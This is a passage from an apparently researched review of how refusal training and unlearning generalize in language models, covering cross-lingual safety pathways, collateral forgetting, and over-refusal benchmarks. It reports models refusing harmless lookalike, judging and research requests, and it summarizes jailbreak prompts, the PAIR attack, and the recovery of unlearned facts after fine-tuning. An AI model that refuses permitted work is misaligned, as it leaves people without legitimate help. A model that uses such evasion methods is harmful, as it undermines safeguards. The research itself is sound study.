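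For each language, they identified the neurons (single units in a layer) that contributed most to refusing harmful prompts, and discarded any that mattered just as much for ordinary prompts. They then linked neurons in neighboring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful prompts, or if altering the first changed the second. They call these links safety pathways. English shared some pathways with each of the other languages.

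To test whether these shared pathways matter, Miao and colleagues replaced the activity of the neurons in them with its average on ordinary prompts. Harmful answers to a set of translated requests rose from 31% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3 8B. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways changed the rates by less than one point. The shared pathways are clearly important for refusal, but the size of these effects is hard to interpret, because disabling all the safety pathways in Qwen raised harmful answers only to 83%, less than disabling the shared ones alone.

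Miao and colleagues also derive when a training step should improve refusal in another language. Their result is close to the learning-dynamics equation of Ren and Sutherland:

$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{other}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{English}} + \alpha \lVert \nabla L_{\text{other}} \rVert^2\right)$$

L is the loss on refusals in each language, η is the step size, and α is the weight of the training examples in the other language. The gradients include only the weights of the shared pathways. The first term is the overlap between the two languages, which is the kernel idea again. The second is the direct effect of training in the other language, which can never make refusals in that language worse. With English training alone, α is zero and the effect on the other language depends entirely on the overlap.

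To check the theory, Miao and colleagues measured how the activity of the shared neurons differs between harmful and ordinary prompts. In every other language tested, this difference pointed in a similar direction to the one in English, and the match was generally closer for languages with more pretraining text. This fits the theory, although the check compared activity, while the equation uses gradients.

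The training experiment updated only the weights in the English safety pathways, which are less than 1% of the model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered on two multilingual tests, averaged over languages.

| Model and test | English only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 5.9% | 1.8% |
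| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 23.4% | 8.3% |

Before training, Gemma's rates of harmful answers were 3.8% on AdvBench-x and 12.3% on MultiJail, so training in English alone produced most of the improvement. In Qwen, English-only training left about three times as many harmful answers as training in several languages did. The size principle may partly explain why the extra languages help, since refusals in several languages rule out the hypothesis that only English requests should be refused.

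Miao and colleagues also trained Gemma with one language left out at a time, then tested it on that language. Across five such languages, harmful answers on MultiJail fell from an average of 10.1% to 3.9%. The drop was larger in Korean (10.2% to 1.9%) than in Bengali (13.0% to 7.3%). These figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper also gives 20.3% as the untrained model's rate for Bengali on the same test. Still, the result agrees with the 44-language study's finding that refusal spreads to new languages once training covers several.

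The evidence on over-refusal is more limited. On XSTest, refusals of harmless prompts fell slightly in Gemma and Llama and rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. But XSTest is in English, so it could not detect an increase like Olmo's, which was entirely in other languages.

### Judging and translating harmful requests

Refusal can also spread from one task to another. For example, a user may ask a model to judge whether a reply to a harmful request was safe. The prompt still contains the harmful words, but the user is not asking for help with the request, so the model should not refuse.

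Azime and colleagues ran into this problem while choosing their judge. They asked three models to assess replies to their prompts, retried each failed judgment up to three times, and counted how many still failed or were blocked.

| Judging model | Harmful prompts in English | Harmful prompts in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

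For harmless prompts, Claude's figures were 3% and 11%, and the other two models never failed. The harmful text therefore caused most of the failures, even though the task was only to classify a reply. The companies' separate filters may have blocked some requests before the models could reply, in which case the table partly measures the filters. Claude and Gemini failed more often on harmful text in African languages than in English, although models are often less likely to refuse harmful requests in such languages.

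*SORRY-Bench* had reported the same problem in 2024. When told to reason step by step before judging a reply, Llama 3 8B reacted to the unsafe request in the material and refused to judge so often that its agreement with people was worse than chance. After fine-tuning on 2,640 examples of human judgments, its agreement score was 81 out of 100, compared with 39 for the original model without the step-by-step instruction. Training on examples of the judging task was enough to teach the model not to refuse it.

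Translation has the same problem. Neuwinger and colleagues explain that a well-aligned model is likely to refuse to translate a harmful prompt, which is one reason developers have so little safety data outside English. The researchers use templates that remove the harmful terms before the model translates the rest of the sentence. The model then refuses far less often, even though the purpose is still to build data that teaches other models to refuse.

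## What unlearning does to neighboring facts

When unlearning spreads too far, a model loses knowledge it should have kept. A model that has unlearned biological weapons should still be able to answer questions about flu vaccines, and one that has unlearned the Challenger disaster should still be able to give the date of the first shuttle flight. In most experiments, the damage to other facts shrinks with their distance from the target, as a generalization gradient would predict. But unlearning can also seriously damage answers to questions that share only a sentence pattern or a single word with the forgotten facts.

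### From biological weapons to the rest of Wikipedia

Rinberg and colleagues made the largest measurement of this damage. Their benchmark adds 352,961 questions about neighboring Wikipedia articles to 1,273 original questions about biological weapons, with at least about 2,600 questions at each of 999 steps of distance. They used it to test versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained with eight methods to unlearn biological weapons.

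The original model was accurate at all distances from the target. After unlearning, accuracy dropped sharply near the target under every method, but it recovered further away under nearly all of them. How far the damage spread depended on the method.

| Method | What the training does | Accuracy further from the target |
|---|---|---|
| ELM | Makes the model answer like one that knows nothing about the subject | Recovers smoothly |
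| Representation rerouting | Turns hidden states for the unwanted text in unrelated directions | Close to the original model's |
| PB&J | Removes directions linked to the subject from the hidden states | Close to the original model's |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | Stays well below the original model's |
| TAR | Prepares the model to resist later attempts to undo the unlearning | Stays well below the original model's |

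The losses reported in earlier tests of the same models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were minimal. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that all eight methods noticeably reduced accuracy even far from the target. That seems inconsistent with their own description of rerouting and PB&J, but the damage from GradDiff and TAR is clear.

The differences between methods partly reflect how strongly each one suppressed the target. Stronger suppression tended to come with more damage to facts far from the target, and the comparison did not control for this. It also did not include a retrained model, so it can't show how much of the loss near the target was collateral forgetting.

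Rinberg and colleagues argue that the shape of the curve depends on the method and not on the model. They tested ELM on Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, and the four curves were nearly identical, which is good evidence that the claim holds for ELM. They describe RMU experiments only on Llama and Zephyr, and they tried the other six methods only on Llama. The curve also depends on when training stops, because accuracy kept falling with RMU, while some of it eventually returned with ELM.

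The most surprising result from Rinberg and colleagues is that the models did much worse on the original weapons questions than on new questions about the nearest topics, a difference they call the "bomb-next-door" gap. They suggest that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. If so, a developer who checks only the original questions could believe that a model has lost its knowledge of a dangerous subject when it can still answer questions about closely related topics.

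Some of the gap may come from the test. Ambiguous names account for part of it, and it looks smaller when measured by cosine than by rank. The generated questions might also be easier than the originals. People found them about equally difficult at every distance, but did not compare them with the original questions. To rule out a difference in difficulty, researchers would have to compare how far accuracy on each set fell from the original model's score.

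GradDiff and TAR may therefore have suppressed too little of the nearby weapons knowledge while also damaging knowledge of unrelated subjects. It is difficult to be sure because the benchmark does not specify which neighboring facts a model should lose.

### A boundary around the Challenger disaster

SUITE, a benchmark by Peleg and colleagues, lists 25 facts to forget about each subject and sorts other knowledge into 16 tiers, from most to least closely related. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers facts about the shuttle other than its loss. Nearby tiers cover related subjects such as the shuttle Columbia and the Columbia disaster, and more distant ones cover other accidents and space missions. Separate sets of questions share only a sentence pattern or a word with the forget questions, and another set tests general knowledge.

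They first trained a small Llama model with data that followed the design of an older benchmark. The forget questions all named Challenger, and the retain questions came only from tiers 1 to 5. They then tested the model as the older benchmark does, with reworded versions of the same retain questions. On this test, none of the methods did much harm to retained knowledge, and some seemed to improve it. Under negative preference optimization (NPO), for instance, the share of correct answers rose from 28% to 77%, but on new questions from the same five tiers it fell from 36% to 21%. The model had memorized the answers it was trained to keep while losing other facts about the same subjects. Dolgova and Stich had predicted this kind of hidden damage from their analysis of a simple classifier.

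SUITE's new questions show how the damage was distributed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. JensUn trains a model to answer forget questions with "No idea" and to keep its original output on retained ones. Peleg and colleagues refined it into JensUn++.

| | Tier 0 (the shuttle) | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Same sentence pattern | Shared word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
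| Before unlearning | 44.0 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| PDU | 12.0 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 64.0 | 88.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |

NPO and PDU come closest to a gradient, with heavy losses in tier 0 and smaller ones further out. After unlearning with RMU, JensUn or JensUn++, the models could no longer answer any of the tier 0 questions about the shuttle, but they lost at most four points in tiers 1 to 5. Tier 0 has only 25 test questions, so each is worth four points, but a fall from 44% to zero is far too large to be noise.

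GradDiff's results fit a semantic gradient worst. Accuracy fell from 36% to 6% on questions that shared only their sentence pattern with the forget questions, such as the one about Usain Bolt's 100 meters. It fell less on tiers 1 to 5, which concern related subjects and started at the same accuracy. In log-odds, the drop was about 2.2 on the sentence-pattern questions and 1.2 to 1.4 on tiers 1 to 5, tiers 6 to 15, the shared-word questions and general knowledge. The damage was therefore roughly uniform outside tier 0 and the sentence-pattern questions.

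Training on the retain set also worked better when the goal was to preserve the model's original output. RMU, JensUn and JensUn++ preserve the original hidden states or probabilities. GradDiff, NPO and PDU instead train on the correct answers, and they did more damage in every tier beyond the first. Training a model to match all its original probabilities provides much more information about what to preserve than training it only to produce the right answer.

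### How a single word can set the boundary

The sharp drop at tier 0 occurs because the word "Challenger" appeared in the older training data only in questions the model was trained to forget, so nothing in the data taught it to separate the disaster from the name.

RMU shows most clearly how unlearning can spread to harmless questions. Peleg and colleagues asked ten such questions containing the word "Challenger", including which letter is the first to appear twice in it. The model trained with RMU answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote the word as "challenger", it gave plausible answers, though often wrong ones, so the effect was apparently tied to the exact spelling, including the capital letter. JensUn had a milder form of the problem, with stray repetitions of "No" in six of the ten answers with the capitalized word and two with the lowercase one. GradDiff's answers were poor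 with either spelling.

A trigger this specific also makes suppression too narrow, because a user can ask about the disaster without naming the shuttle, as SUITE's indirect questions do. After RMU, the model revealed only 4% of the facts when asked directly. Adding indirect questions raised the figure to 80%, and reverse questions, which give the fact and ask for the subject, revealed all of them. Suppression triggered by the shuttle's name can therefore explain both why the model could not say when Challenger first flew and why it still revealed how long its last flight lasted.

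Each question in SUITE has 15 reworded versions, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it. This makes SUITE a strict test of forgetting, but its retained score is an average.

### What better training data changed

Peleg and colleagues then trained the models on SUITE's own training data. The forget side now included reverse questions. The retain side added questions about the shuttle, more distant subjects, and general knowledge, as well as questions that shared a word or sentence pattern with the forget questions. Indirect questions appeared only in the test. The table shows percentages before and after the change in data.

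| | Facts revealed by direct questions | By direct or indirect questions | By reverse questions | Retained questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 → 8 | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 → 12 | 24 → 20 | 92 → 24 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 4 → 8 | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
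| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

Before unlearning, the model revealed 92% of the facts when asked directly and all of them when asked in reverse, and it answered 51.1% of the retained questions correctly. The new data helped most methods both forget more and retain more, so the choice is not only between wider and narrower suppression. NPO forgot far more but retained slightly less. The new data did not fix RMU, which still failed to forget even when its training included reverse questions.

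Better data may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each dataset. GradDiff's learning rate on SUITE was a tenth of its rate on the older data, and its retain loss had twice the relative weight. These gentler settings would probably have reduced the damage by themselves. JensUn is a better test of the data's effect, because it improved on both sides even though its learning rate went up.

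It is less clear which part of the new data matters most. When the researchers ran JensUn++ with one set of retain questions left out at a time, the retained score fell from 50.5% to 48.5% without the sentence-pattern questions, 49.5% without the shared-word questions and 50.0% without the general-knowledge questions. These differences are small enough to be chance. The shared-word questions may have added little because the tier 0 questions also contain the word "Challenger".

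Pairing had a larger effect. In SUITE's training data, each forget question has a matching retain question in the same format, so the format does not indicate which answer to suppress. Without the pairing, the share of facts revealed by at least one type of question rose from 4% to 40% for GradDiff, from 12% to 28% for NPO and from 36% to 72% for PDU. The retained scores showed no clear trend. Pairing therefore mostly helped the models forget, although one might have expected it to protect the facts they were meant to keep.

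### Forgetting several subjects

Peleg and colleagues also had models unlearn four subjects one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the small Llama model lost in each group of tiers. No training question came from tiers 11 to 15.

| | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 |
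|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 26.7 | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| NPO | 20.0 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| JensUn | 18.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| PDU | 13.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| JensUn++ | 5.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Damage was greatest in tier 0 under every method, even with training questions about the closest subjects. It was smaller in the other tiers but did not keep shrinking with distance. GradDiff did about twice as much damage in the most distant tiers as in the middle ones, perhaps because its retain training covered the middle tiers but not the most distant ones. If so, the damage to a fact depends on its distance from the retain set as well as from the forget set.

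In Qwen3.5 9B, PDU lowered accuracy by 26.7 points in tier 0 and 26.4 points in tiers 11 to 15, whereas it barely affected the distant tiers in Llama. This counts against the claim that the curve is characteristic of the method, although the settings also differed between the two models.

In Llama, JensUn++ did the least damage near the boundary (tier 0), and the model revealed only 3% of the forgotten facts. JensUn++ trains the model to refuse in a full sentence, sometimes after part of the old answer has appeared. Without that step, the model revealed 48% of the Challenger facts. But when Ministral 3B unlearned all four subjects at once with JensUn++, its tier 0 accuracy fell from 38.7% to 22.7%, although it revealed none of the forgotten facts.

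Fine-tuning a model on neighboring facts can also bring back some of the facts it had unlearned. Peleg and colleagues took models that had unlearned the four subjects together and fine-tuned them on the retain questions alone. In Llama, the share of forgotten facts that leaked rose from 38% to 62% after GradDiff, and from 8% to 11% after JensUn++. In Ministral, it rose from zero to 23% after JensUn++. The facts that came back had evidently been suppressed and not erased.

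### Closeness inside the model

SUITE's tiers reflect how closely related the subjects seem to people and to the language model that helped write the tiers. Distances between hidden states in the unlearned model may predict the damage better. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, tested this on facts about well-known people. They measured how far each retained question's hidden states were from those of the forget set, and how much the model's answer changed after unlearning. The closer a retained question was to the forget set, the more its answer deteriorated.

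They then used these distances to decide which questions to practice more often. They ranked the N retained questions from nearest to furthest and gave the question at rank r the weight

$$w(r) = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{r}{\alpha N}\right)$$

Here α is the share of questions that get extra practice, and β sets how much the nearest ones get. With 1,000 questions, α = 0.2 and β = 2, the nearest question would come up about three times as often as a distant one, and the question at rank 100 would come up twice as often as a distant one. Questions from rank 200 onward would get no extra practice.

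Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model unlearn facts, rewarding or penalizing the answers it wrote. Extra training on the nearest questions raised the retained score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, and hardly affected forgetting. The original model scored 87.6, so most of the damage remained. Because the test questions were also about neighboring facts, the gain might have come with a loss of more distant knowledge, but the model's scores on general tests stayed about the same.

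This experiment is more convincing than a correlation because changing the training produced the expected benefit. The distances were measured before the main training, and in a check on some of the questions, they changed by only 1.1% on average during it. Unlearning itself is therefore unlikely to have created the similarity.

Another way to measure closeness is to count links in a graph of facts. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) represents knowledge as a graph in which people, places and things are points and each fact is a link between two of them. A model made to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize should still know where he was born. The retained facts are about the same person or thing as the forgotten fact but involve a different kind of relation. The two answers must also be more than three links apart, so that nobody could work out the forgotten fact from the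 retained one.

Such a separation does not guarantee that the facts are far apart inside the model. Dahal and colleagues warn that unlearning could damage a fact that is distant in the graph but has similar hidden states. They also prove a limit on how precise a small training step can be. Suppose a step changes the weights by Δθ and moves the hidden state of the forgotten question from zᵢ by Δzᵢ. The hidden state zⱼ of another question then moves by at least

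$$\lVert \Delta z_j \rVert \geq \lVert \Delta z_i \rVert - L\,\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert\,\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert$$

The constant L limits how quickly the effect of a weight change can vary from one hidden state to another. If the forgotten question moves by 2 units and L‖Δθ‖ is 4, a question whose hidden state is 0.25 units away must move by at least 1 unit. At a distance of 0.5 units or more, the bound no longer guarantees any movement, though the question may still move.

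The bound applies to any small step, even one that includes training on the neighbors. Retain training cannot stop the model's behavior on a very close neighbor from shifting along with its behavior on the forgotten question, but it can keep the neighbor's answer correct despite the shift. Dahal and colleagues' method does this by training on up to ten neighboring facts for each forgotten one. The comparison with NPO is roughly fair in Mistral 7B, where both methods suppressed almost all direct answers. There, Dahal and colleagues' method scored 0.84 on retained facts and NPO scored 0.72. In Llama 3 8B, NPO scored higher on retained facts, 0.94 to 0.70, but the comparison is not fair because NPO had forgotten much less.

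### Harmful answers the model never unlearned

A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge cannot list every dangerous answer, so some spread is welcome. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found a great deal of spread. The researchers took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, trained models on harmful answers to 100 of them, mixed with 1,000 ordinary conversations, and tested the models on the other 100. Some of the training methods only suppressed the harmful answers, while the team's own method, Safe Unlearning, also taught the model to refuse.

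The table shows how many of these untrained requests still drew a harmful answer. In each model's second column, the request came inside one of ten prompts, none seen in training, that people had written to get around refusals.

| | Mistral 7B, asked directly | Mistral 7B, inside a trick prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | Llama 3.1 8B, inside a trick prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 67% | 74.2% | 25% | 67.8% |
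| Refusal training | 34% | 27.3% | 17% | 54.3% |
| RMU | 2% | 14.6% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Representation rerouting | 0% | 7.4% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1% | 1.7% | 0% | 0.8% |

Unlearning spread much further than refusal training on the same requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what each method trains on. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse plain requests, but a trick prompt can make the same request look very different and change its hidden states, so the model may not recognize it. Unlearning trains on the harmful answers, which stay much the same whatever the prompt and resemble each other across requests. For example, advice to use a false ID could appear in answers about several different crimes.

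The word probabilities support this explanation. In an answer to a request about hiring a hitman, which was not in the training set, the probability of "criminal" fell from 51% to about 0.004%. The probability of the harmless opening word "Here" fell from 23% to almost zero in one harmful answer but stayed at about 93% in an answer about business etiquette in Japan. Unlearning evidently suppressed words depending on the request rather than in every answer.

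The training requests were a random half of the benchmark and covered many kinds of harm, including illegal gun purchases and the contamination of a water supply. The title suggests a wider spread than the experiment tested, because no model unlearned theft alone before being tested on questions about bombs. The results show that suppression can spread from a varied set of harmful answers to others in the same collection, which is useful to a developer but less surprising than a spread from theft alone to bombs.

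They also don't show that the dangerous knowledge is gone. A model can assign a harmful answer a tiny probability and still contain the facts behind it, just as Peleg and colleagues' forgotten facts returned after fine-tuning. That may be why suppression seems to spread so much further here than in Rinberg and colleagues' tests. Harmful answers share phrases, steps and a recognizable purpose, while two multiple-choice questions about related germs may share very little that a model could learn to suppress.

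Suppression mostly did not spread to related harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 such questions about topics close to what the models had unlearned, such as how cash machines work and what legal uses a VPN has. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. These questions are clearly innocent, but on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 29.6%. Rerouting raised it only to 5.2% and suppressed harmful answers not covered in training almost as well, so wide suppression of harmful answers need not cause much over-refusal.

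The spread was weakest for harmful requests that have many possible answers. Bomb-making instructions draw on a limited number of steps, so suppressing some of them affects most versions of the answer. But an article that falsely minimizes a genocide can be written in many ways that need not share any phrase or fact. Such open-ended requests accounted for many of the failures against PAIR, an attack in which another program keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. After Safe Unlearning, PAIR still got harmful answers from Llama on 15% of the requests not used in training, and from Mistral on 26%.

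A test on 240 questions from another benchmark, covering 16 risk categories, exposed two more weaknesses in Llama. One involved implicit harms, as when a user asks the model to sort people's profiles by nationality and the result is discriminatory. The other involved harms that depend on context or policy. For example, instructions for building a chemical sprayer could help a gardener or a poisoner, and the answer might be identical in both cases, so unlearning it would also take it away from the gardener.

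## Refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A model should answer a harmless request even if it sounds dangerous. Recent models rarely refuse the questions in the oldest test of over-refusal, but most refuse at least a quarter of those in the hardest test. Xue and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on where refusal stops, using harmless rewrites of their training prompts.

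### Early tests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. One is about where to buy a can of coke, which could mean the drink or the drug. Others are about violence in a video game or the private details of a fictional character. The paper also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by changing as few words as possible in safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process became a question about killing a person.

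The table shows how often two models fully refused some of the safe types. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

| Type of safe question | Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous act in a safe setting, such as a game | 96% | 60% | 0% |
| Private details of a fictional character | 44% | 16% | 52% |
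| Dangerous verb with a safe target, such as gutting a fish | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| Word with a second, dangerous meaning | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| Details of public figures and places | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| All 250 questions | 38% | 14% | 6.4% |

The two models were sensitive to different kinds of resemblance, so no single scale of similarity to harmful requests would predict both sets of refusals. Removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's refusals by more than half with no change to the weights, so training alone does not determine how far refusal spreads.

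Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. This fits the can of coke example but is only part of the explanation. Llama 2 mostly identified questions about games correctly but still refused to help with killing "in a video game or in real life".

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such questions in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts and turn each into five that sound harmful but are not. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. The roughly 1,000 that at least three large or recent models refused became a hard subset.

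On the hard subset, Llama 2 70B refused 96% of the prompts, Llama 3 70B refused 38%, and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3%. For Google's Gemini models, the rate instead rose from 10% for version 1.0 Pro to 88% for 1.5 Pro. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. Most of the safer models were safer partly because they refused more of everything that sounded dangerous.

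The hard subset probably exaggerates over-refusal. Its prompts were chosen because models, including some of those under test, refused them. It may also contain prompts that really are harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful. That could still be some 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset, and choosing prompts that several models refuse would tend to select the harmful ones.

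### Refusal rates in 2025 and 2026

As models have improved, test writers have made their questions harder. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one model write prompts that sounded harmful and another criticize them. They kept only prompts that at least one model in a pool refused, and people then checked the 1,100 prompts in the test set. Of the 29 models tested in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 answered 88% of the prompts, but GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered fewer than half.

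Jordan (2026) ran these tests on six models in August 2026 for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judging models from other companies both classified it as one. The first three columns show refusals of harmless prompts, and the last shows refusals of harmful ones.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
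|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

XSTest no longer separates these models, but the other two tests do. The trade-off from 2024 also persists, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the HarmBench and OR-Bench columns, although this is based on only six models. Anthropic reported a similar pattern in cybersecurity coding tasks, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

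The table includes only refusals that the model itself wrote. Some companies also run classifiers, separate systems that can block a request before the model answers it. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. On HarmBench it blocked 34.6%, which largely explains why the model's own refusal rate there looks so low. Anthropic described Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. That is true of the model's own refusals, but users also get no answer when the classifier blocks a harmless request.

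Classifiers caused more trouble for Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but that the cybersecurity classifiers would still block some harmless uses to keep a wider safety margin. Like the gates used for unlearning, such classifiers provide little evidence of how the effects of training spread inside the language model.

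The tests of lookalikes all use prompts near the boundary, so they are a poor guide to how often users meet a refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead used 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of the prompts may be harmful, so the right rate may not be zero. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* gives lower rates, from 0.05% to 0.23%, for three Claude models in Anthropic's own tests of harmless requests in 2025. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which used prompts about biological research, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for several models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate research requests.

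A rate between those extremes could mean that a model refuses some prompts every time or that it refuses each prompt some of the time. Jordan sent each refused prompt from the non-harmful collections four more times. Among prompts with enough clear verdicts, only 2% to 15% got both refusals and answers, depending on the model. Under a looser rule for disputed replies, the share rose to between 22% and 35%. Each model therefore seems to treat most prompts consistently, and an average such as Haiku's 32.8% mostly reflects the share of prompts it consistently refuses.

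### Training prompts with the harm removed

These benchmarks can't show how refusal varies with distance from the prompts used to train the models to refuse, because nobody knows that distance. Xue and colleagues knew the training prompts. They had GPT-4o pick out the harmless events in each harmful prompt and write a sanitized version that kept those events and dropped the harm. If GPT-4o would not answer the sanitized prompt, they tried again. They then had it rewrite the sanitized prompts at the three levels described earlier, from a change of wording (level 1) to the loss of any number of elements (level 3).

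The table gives their full results for an "uncensored" Llama 3 and a Llama 2 chat model. The figures in brackets are the rise, in percentage points, over the same model before training. The Llama 2 training was "prefilled": each refusal followed a few words of a compliant answer, so that the model learned to refuse even after starting to help.

| Training | Sanitized prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
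|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusals and helpful replies | 71.4% (67.7) | 70.6% (67.3) | 64.3% (61.1) | 45.4% (43.4) |
| Llama 3, refusals only | 100% (96.4) | 100% (96.8) | 99.6% (96.4) | 96.4% (94.4) |
| Llama 2, prefilled, refusals and helpful replies | 66.9% (44.8) | 66.1% (49.5) | 62.3% (47.4) | 31.7% (28.5) |
| Llama 2, prefilled, refusals only | 94.7% (72.6) | 94.4% (77.7) | 92.0% (77.1) | 61.9% (58.6) |

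The first row looks most like a generalization gradient. The refusal rate hardly changes when only the wording does, with a difference of two prompts out of 248 between the sanitized prompts and level 1. It then falls by 6 points, and then by another 19. The untrained model refused so few of these prompts that subtracting its rates barely alters the curve.

With no helpful replies in the training, the Llama 3 curve sits so close to the 100% ceiling that its slope is invisible.

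In the last row, raw refusal falls slightly from the sanitized prompts to level 1, but the rise over the untrained model grows from 72.6 to 77.7 points. The larger rise may reflect a lower starting point, since the untrained Llama 2 already refused 22% of the sanitized prompts but only 17% at level 1, leaving training more room to add refusals at level 1. It therefore need not indicate peak shift, in which the effect is strongest a step away from the training prompts. If no prompt went from refused to answered, training made the model refuse 93% of the prompts it had previously answered, both in the sanitized set and at level 1. The share was 91% at level 2 and 61% at level 3.

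The levels are only ranked, so the data can't show which of several shapes the rises in the first row follow. If the step from level 2 to level 3 is about three times as long as the step from level 1 to level 2, the points lie on a straight line. If it is three and a half times as long, they fit an exponential that drops to zero, as in Shepard's law. Either ratio is plausible, because a level 2 prompt could lose only one element and a level 3 prompt several. If the steps are equal, the curve gets steeper with distance, as a bell curve does near its peak, and Shepard's law doesn't hold for these prompts.

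However the levels are spaced, refusal falls as more of the original content is removed, and it is still 43 points above the untrained rate at the last level. The series ends before refusal returns to normal, so the full width of the curve is unknown.

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which adds some uncertainty. Jordan compared a similar method, which matches a response's opening words, with the two judging models and found errors in both directions. The matching method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judging models, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the matching method gave a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judging models.

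For Llama 2, the discrepancy may be much larger. Xue and colleagues report that the untrained 7B chat model refused 4.9% of OR-Bench's hard subset, while Cui and colleagues, using GPT-4 as the judge, report 87.4% for Llama 2 7B. The scoring or test conditions must have differed. If keyword matching missed many of the untrained model's refusals, the rises in the two Llama 2 rows are too large. The Llama 3 rows are more reliable because that model had been modified to refuse very little.

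### Harmless examples from near and far

Refusal training includes helpful replies meant to keep refusal from spreading to harmless requests. Xue and colleagues tested whether the similarity between these examples and the harmful ones matters. They trained models on the same harmful prompts plus either about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset, or 248 harmless examples built from the sanitized prompts. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3.

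| | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 close examples |
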